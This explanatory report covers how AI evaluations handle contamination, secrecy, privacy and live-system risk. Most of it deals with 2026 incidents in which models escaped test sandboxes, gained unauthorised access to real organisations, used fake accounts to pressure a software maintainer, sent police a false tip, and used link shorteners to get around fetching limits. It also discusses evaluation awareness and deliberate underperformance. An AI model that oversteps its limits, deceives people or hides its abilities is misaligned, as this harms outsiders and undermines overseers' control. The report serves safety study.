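Some designers put a marker string in their files, a unique sequence of characters that developers can search for to filter those files out of their training data. A model that can reproduce the string has almost certainly seen material containing it, but failure to reproduce it doesn't prove that the model hasn't. *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that markers do not stop a developer who wants to train on the test. They also fail with honest developers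 if copies of the test lack the marker. Han and colleagues found copies of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA that other people had stripped of their markers.

Another option is to let auditors examine the tasks, graders and logs together without making any of them public. But the evaluator may choose friendly auditors, and a small group will probably find fewer faults than a large research community. An independent body can run the secret test itself, which removes one conflict of interest. In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched such a program, AITE. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that developers can't see the test data in advance and that the program will start with models that handle both images and text. Outsiders still have to trust that NIST's questions are good.

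### Privacy and dangerous material

Some material should stay private even if its release would not affect later scores. Logs can contain customers' details, passwords or trade secrets, and Kirgis and colleagues expect developers to raise these concerns when asked to publish their logs. The researchers propose removing sensitive details and giving independent evaluators controlled access to the rest.

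Designers can avoid much of the problem by keeping personal data out of the test. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which published logs of failures by teams of agents, used tasks from public benchmarks and a browser without anyone's personal profile. Software then removed file paths and possible personal identifiers, and people inspected every log before its release. Agents that serve real customers or use real accounts can't avoid personal data, so their logs need much more redaction.

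Redaction can remove the evidence that outsiders are looking for. A rule that blanked out every phone number, for example, would have hidden the fictional one that the agent gave Apple in CRUX #1. If the evaluator replaces each sensitive value with a hash, readers can still see whether an agent charged the same card twice, but they don't learn the card number. But an ordinary hash isn't safe for short numbers. Anyone can calculate the hashes of all ten billion ten-digit phone numbers and look for a match, so the evaluator has to mix in a secret key.

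Dangerous material needs stricter limits on publication. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) covers jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. It recommends withholding the exact prompts, reusable templates and attack software, and telling developers only about the general weakness. This protects the public and keeps the test valid, because a developer who knew the exact prompts could block them without fixing the weakness. The full evidence stays in secure storage for authorized auditors, so nobody has to rely on the developer's word alone.

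### What evaluators disclose now

Official guidance is still at an early stage. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. The draft is voluntary and applies to agents as well as language models, but it is limited to automated benchmarks and so does not cover evaluations such as CRUX #1. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (July 2026) excludes agentic evaluations and refers readers to NIST's draft and a protocol from METR. In August, NIST also proposed a method for organizations to design their own tests, including tests of agents, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

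Angulo and colleagues propose a short form to accompany each score, with four fields: results for important subgroups, the effort spent eliciting the model's capabilities, controls against each of the five kinds of contamination, and whether others can generate fresh versions of the test. An evaluator can enter "unknown", which is often the only honest answer about a closed model's training data. Readers can easily spot a missing answer, but they can't tell from the form whether the answers given are true.

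Two outside readers checked 38 documents, including developers' reports and benchmark papers, to see how much each already disclosed about one of its scores. Only 13% fully described the elicitation effort, 5% fully addressed direct contamination, and none addressed all five kinds of contamination. The readers often disagreed, with a median kappa of 0.21 across the eight items they rated, so the percentages are rough. Much of the disagreement was about whether an item applied to a document.

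ClawProBench proposes labeling each entry on its leaderboard to show whether developers tuned the agent's prompts on practice tasks and whether the agent had been exposed to the benchmark. The labels could help readers compare entries, but their accuracy depends on what developers know and are willing to admit.

Ghosh and colleagues' Evaluation Cards system assembles records from existing sources, so evaluators don't have to fill in another form. It shows which settings are missing, how well the benchmark is documented, who reported a score, and whether other reports agree. It also traces each score to the exact questions and scoring rule behind it. For example, a reported 99.4% for GPT-5 "on MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced part of a 500-question version of the benchmark.

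The biggest gaps are in run settings, even though publishing them does almost no harm to later tests. In the collection, 96.5% of results lack at least one basic setting that another team would need to repeat the test, such as the prompt template or the maximum output length. Where a developer and an outside party both reported the same result, the outside parties provided 16.6% of these settings and the developers provided none.

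## What happens when a test touches real systems, or the agent suspects a test?

Testing an agent on a live website is realistic because pages change and people don't follow a script, but the agent's mistakes affect those people. In the App Store study, an agent gave Apple an invented phone number. In AI Village, agents tried to email hundreds of strangers. Evaluators can protect outsiders by sealing off the environment, but an agent that notices the environment isn't real may behave differently than it would in actual use.

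### A boundary that nobody had checked

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then searched its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports three incidents among 141,006 reviewed runs in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. In the most serious one, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

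In each test, the model had to find a piece of data hidden in a fictional network. Anthropic had told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they could reach it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the partner whose environments Anthropic was using.

Several checks could have prevented this or revealed it sooner. Neither company had properly tested every route to the internet before the runs began, and nobody monitored the runs as they happened. The prompt set no limits on where a model could look for the data, and in one test the fictional company shared its name with a real company's website. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation runs, after they finished. Six runs caused the three incidents, so a random 10% sample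 would have had a 47% chance of including any of them. The earliest dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic initially managed to reach had not noticed anything.

In September, Anthropic reported that its review had overlooked a set of runs with internet access, which contained a fourth incident, from January. The model had broken into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training. Software narrowed these to 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found no other case as severe.

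### Did the models simply believe the prompt?

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, which seemed to believe that everything they reached was part of the exercise. By September, it no longer accepted this explanation and regretted making strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they had written.

The change came mainly from experiments on the run by Claude Mythos 5. Researchers restarted the run from various points and altered the evidence the model saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed single results from the run, without the history, to fresh copies of the model, which were much more likely to recognise that the results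 came from a real system. Since Mythos 5 could read the evidence correctly, the false statement in the prompt can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic calls the problem biased reasoning, because the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead with the attack much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. An unreleased research model stopped unprompted once it realised that its target was real, which made Anthropic somewhat optimistic about newer models in July. But the model carried on in most reruns, so it may have stopped by chance the first time.

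### Internet access on purpose

AISI also had an incident that month, although its evaluators knew that their agents could reach the internet. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the evaluators allowed internet access so that the agents would have the tools a real attacker would have. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one challenge. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of these, out of its 43 runs.

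In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried and failed to get harmful code into a real software project, creating fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into approving it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that AISI found no evidence of real-world harm and acknowledged that its own design choices had enabled the behaviour to some degree. A better check of the network boundary would not have helped, because the connection was supposed to be open.

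### A form that the rules left out

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes less severe actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Among other things, Claude models exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form and got around restrictions on paid data. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and notified each agency.

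Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip through a police form. The model had been told to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which concerned an unsolved homicide. It claimed to have seen someone matching the description nearby, although the page gave no description. Its instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The tip, dated July 18, ended up as spam and never reached investigators. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

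A list of forbidden actions protects outsiders only if its author anticipates every harmful action, which is unrealistic when the model can visit any page on the web. A list of permitted actions, such as reading pages and following links, would have prevented the false tip, but it would also have ruled out many of the tasks the model was supposed to try.

After these cases, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

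### What does the suspension cost?

An isolated copy of the police page would have revealed the same mistake without bothering anyone. But nobody can build working copies of every page that a random selection might reach, and a test on a few frozen websites finds only mistakes that are possible on those sites.

Cutting off internet access also has drawbacks. AISI allows access because a test may understate how much a model would help an attacker if attackers can use the internet and the agent under test can't. Some evaluations are impossible in a sealed environment, such as having an agent publish an app in the App Store. Deployed agents also browse the live web, so a developer that never tests there may learn of some mistakes only from its customers. For cyberattacks, customers' agents at least have safeguards that evaluators deliberately switch off.

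The suspension is still reasonable. The police had not agreed to a test and gained nothing from it, so before ending the suspension, evaluators should show that they can stop an agent in time. Until then, they can recover some of the realism by using live services whose operators have agreed to the test.

### How often do models recognise a test?

Isolation can also change what an agent believes about its situation. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Kapoor and colleagues cite work by Anthropic, Apollo Research and OpenAI that documented it across several generations of models. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues measured evaluation awareness after the AISI incident in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). In each of their 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, the agent has a permitted target that it has so far failed to reach. Software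 generates fake replies to the agent's tool calls, so the agent can't affect anyone.

The table shows how often each model tried to deliver harmful code to someone outside the exercise, and how often its reasoning included a statement that its tool results were fabricated.

| Model | Tried to deliver harmful code | Stated that tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
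| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

A model that thinks its surroundings are fake may attack because it expects no victims, in which case the test overstates the danger in actual use. GPT-6 Astra's 32% may be too high for this reason, although its attacks still went beyond its instructions. A model that thinks somebody is grading its conduct may hold back and look safer than it is. The newer Claude models, which hardly ever attacked, suspected a test of their conduct much more often than Mythos 5 did. So Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better conduct rather than better recognition of tests. GPT-5.5's 0% is not very reassuring either, because the reasons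 it gave for not completing an attack were mainly practical obstacles.

Written reasoning probably understates how often models recognise a test. Mythos 5 mentioned that its conduct might be being tested in only 2% of runs, but when researchers asked afterwards what the evaluation was for, it identified this purpose 45% of the time. The question may have given it the idea in some cases, so the rate during the runs could lie anywhere between 2% and 45%.

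Results also depend heavily on the scenario. In Anthropic's simulated replication of its own incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. AISI's figures for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 are 1% or less. Anthropic's task had no solution within the permitted scope, which may explain part of the difference.

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took these harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. But Mythos 5 had also described its target as simulated when it was attacking a real maintainer. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

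### Does awareness spoil a test of ability?

In the App Store study, Kapoor and colleagues told the agent it was being evaluated. They expected that a capable agent would often work this out anyway. They argue that awareness is mainly a problem for tests of conduct, where an agent may behave well only because it expects to be watched. In a test of ability, they say, success shows that the agent has the ability, whether or not it knew about the test.

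This argument is right about successes that an agent earns by doing the task. An agent that recognises a public benchmark might look up the answers instead, but its log would usually show that. The argument doesn't cover failures, because an agent can fail on purpose, as OpenAI's o3 planned to do in one of Apollo Research's tests. A low score from such a model is poor evidence that it lacks the ability.

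Deliberate underperformance matters most when a low score is reassuring. Developers test hacking skills partly to decide which safeguards a model needs, so if a model hid its skills, they might release it with too few safeguards.

Suppose an agent succeeds with probability a when it tries, but fails on purpose in a share u of its runs. Its measured success rate is then

a × (1 − u)

If an agent succeeds in none of 30 runs, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its measured success rate at about 10%. If it held back in half of those runs, its success rate when it tries could be as high as 20%. If it held back in nine out of ten, the result would be compatible with almost any success rate. More runs would not help if the agent fails on purpose every time.

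Evaluators can check whether an agent is holding back by giving it the same tasks twice, telling it once that a high score will lead to restrictions and once that the score has no consequences. The tasks are equally hard either way, so a clearly lower score when restrictions are at stake would suggest that the agent is holding back. Equal scores would be weaker evidence of honesty, since the agent might not believe what it was told in either case.

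Suspecting a test can also lower an agent's score when the agent isn't trying to fail, as probably happened when Claude Fable 5.2 suspected that the suppliers in Vending-Bench 2 were fake. Neither explanation seems likely for the rejected papers in the second CRUX study, because the agents ran hundreds of experiments over several days.

### Safeguards and their limits

After the July incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and set conditions for resuming them. By default, these evaluations must now run in a sealed environment, and someone must verify the seal before each one. Partners should also have the model try to escape first, under close human supervision. These checks are limited by what the people and models involved can find, and OpenAI's models had escaped through a previously unknown flaw. Evaluators also need to enforce the boundary outside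 the agent's own tools. Anthropic disclosed in October that Claude had used link-shortening services to get around limits in its page-fetching tool.

Anthropic also asks partners to confirm that each task has a solution, because agents often look for other routes when their target is offline. But testing whether an agent will give up requires an impossible task, and Anthropic has since added one to its own pre-release tests. Such tests need especially good isolation, and the January incident suggests that the agent also needs a way to stop.

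The prompt should state the permitted targets and actions, and phrase the limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still applies if the connection turns out to be open, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false and gives the model a reason to treat whatever it finds as fake. A clear statement of scope would probably have helped with Opus 4.7, which responded to clues about authorisation, but it can't be the only protection. In their simulated replay of the AISI incident, Järviniemi and colleagues gave Mythos 5 many signs that the maintainer was real and an explicit instruction not to attack. The model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs (exact 95% interval about 3% to 31%). The instruction was in a summary of the model's earlier work, and it might have more effect in the main prompt.

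Live monitoring can stop an agent that ignores its instructions. Anthropic's new monitor checks for attempts to escape the environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action, ends the run and alerts a person. When Anthropic tested its live monitors on the behaviour from the incidents, they caught it reliably. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning after the run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning made the simulation seem real. Monitors therefore also need to check actions and network traffic.

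False alarms are a problem in long runs. If a monitor ends a run whenever it flags an action, and it wrongly flags one harmless action in 10,000, it will end 18% of harmless runs of 2,000 actions. The runs it ends may be the most unusual ones, so leaving them out can distort the score.

Human approval works best for a few steps that are easy to identify and hard to undo. In the App Store study, a person had to approve the app's public release, and Kapoor and colleagues treated this as a final safeguard. By then, the agent had already sent Apple the invented phone number. Requiring approval for every form would have caught the number, but it would also have slowed the agent down, and a person who has approved a hundred harmless forms may not read the next one carefully.

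AISI made similar changes before it resumed most of its testing in the autumn, with monitoring during runs and tighter control of internet access. AISI (2026) says an evaluation environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

If these protections fail, evaluators should quickly notify the people affected. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on July 24 and contacted the organisations on July 27, while the Philadelphia police complained of a two-month delay. Quick notice can limit further damage but can't undo the intrusion. Advance notice would let people object or prepare, but it can change the outcome being measured. For example, a reviewer who knows that an agent built an app may examine it differently. Evaluators also can't give advance notice when they don't know which sites an agent will visit.

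Outsiders may also be unable to check how serious an incident was. In its October disclosure, Anthropic withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Readers therefore have to rely on Anthropic's judgement that the impact was minimal. Anthropic has agreed to let METR independently investigate the four cybersecurity incidents, with access to the transcripts and Anthropic's employees.
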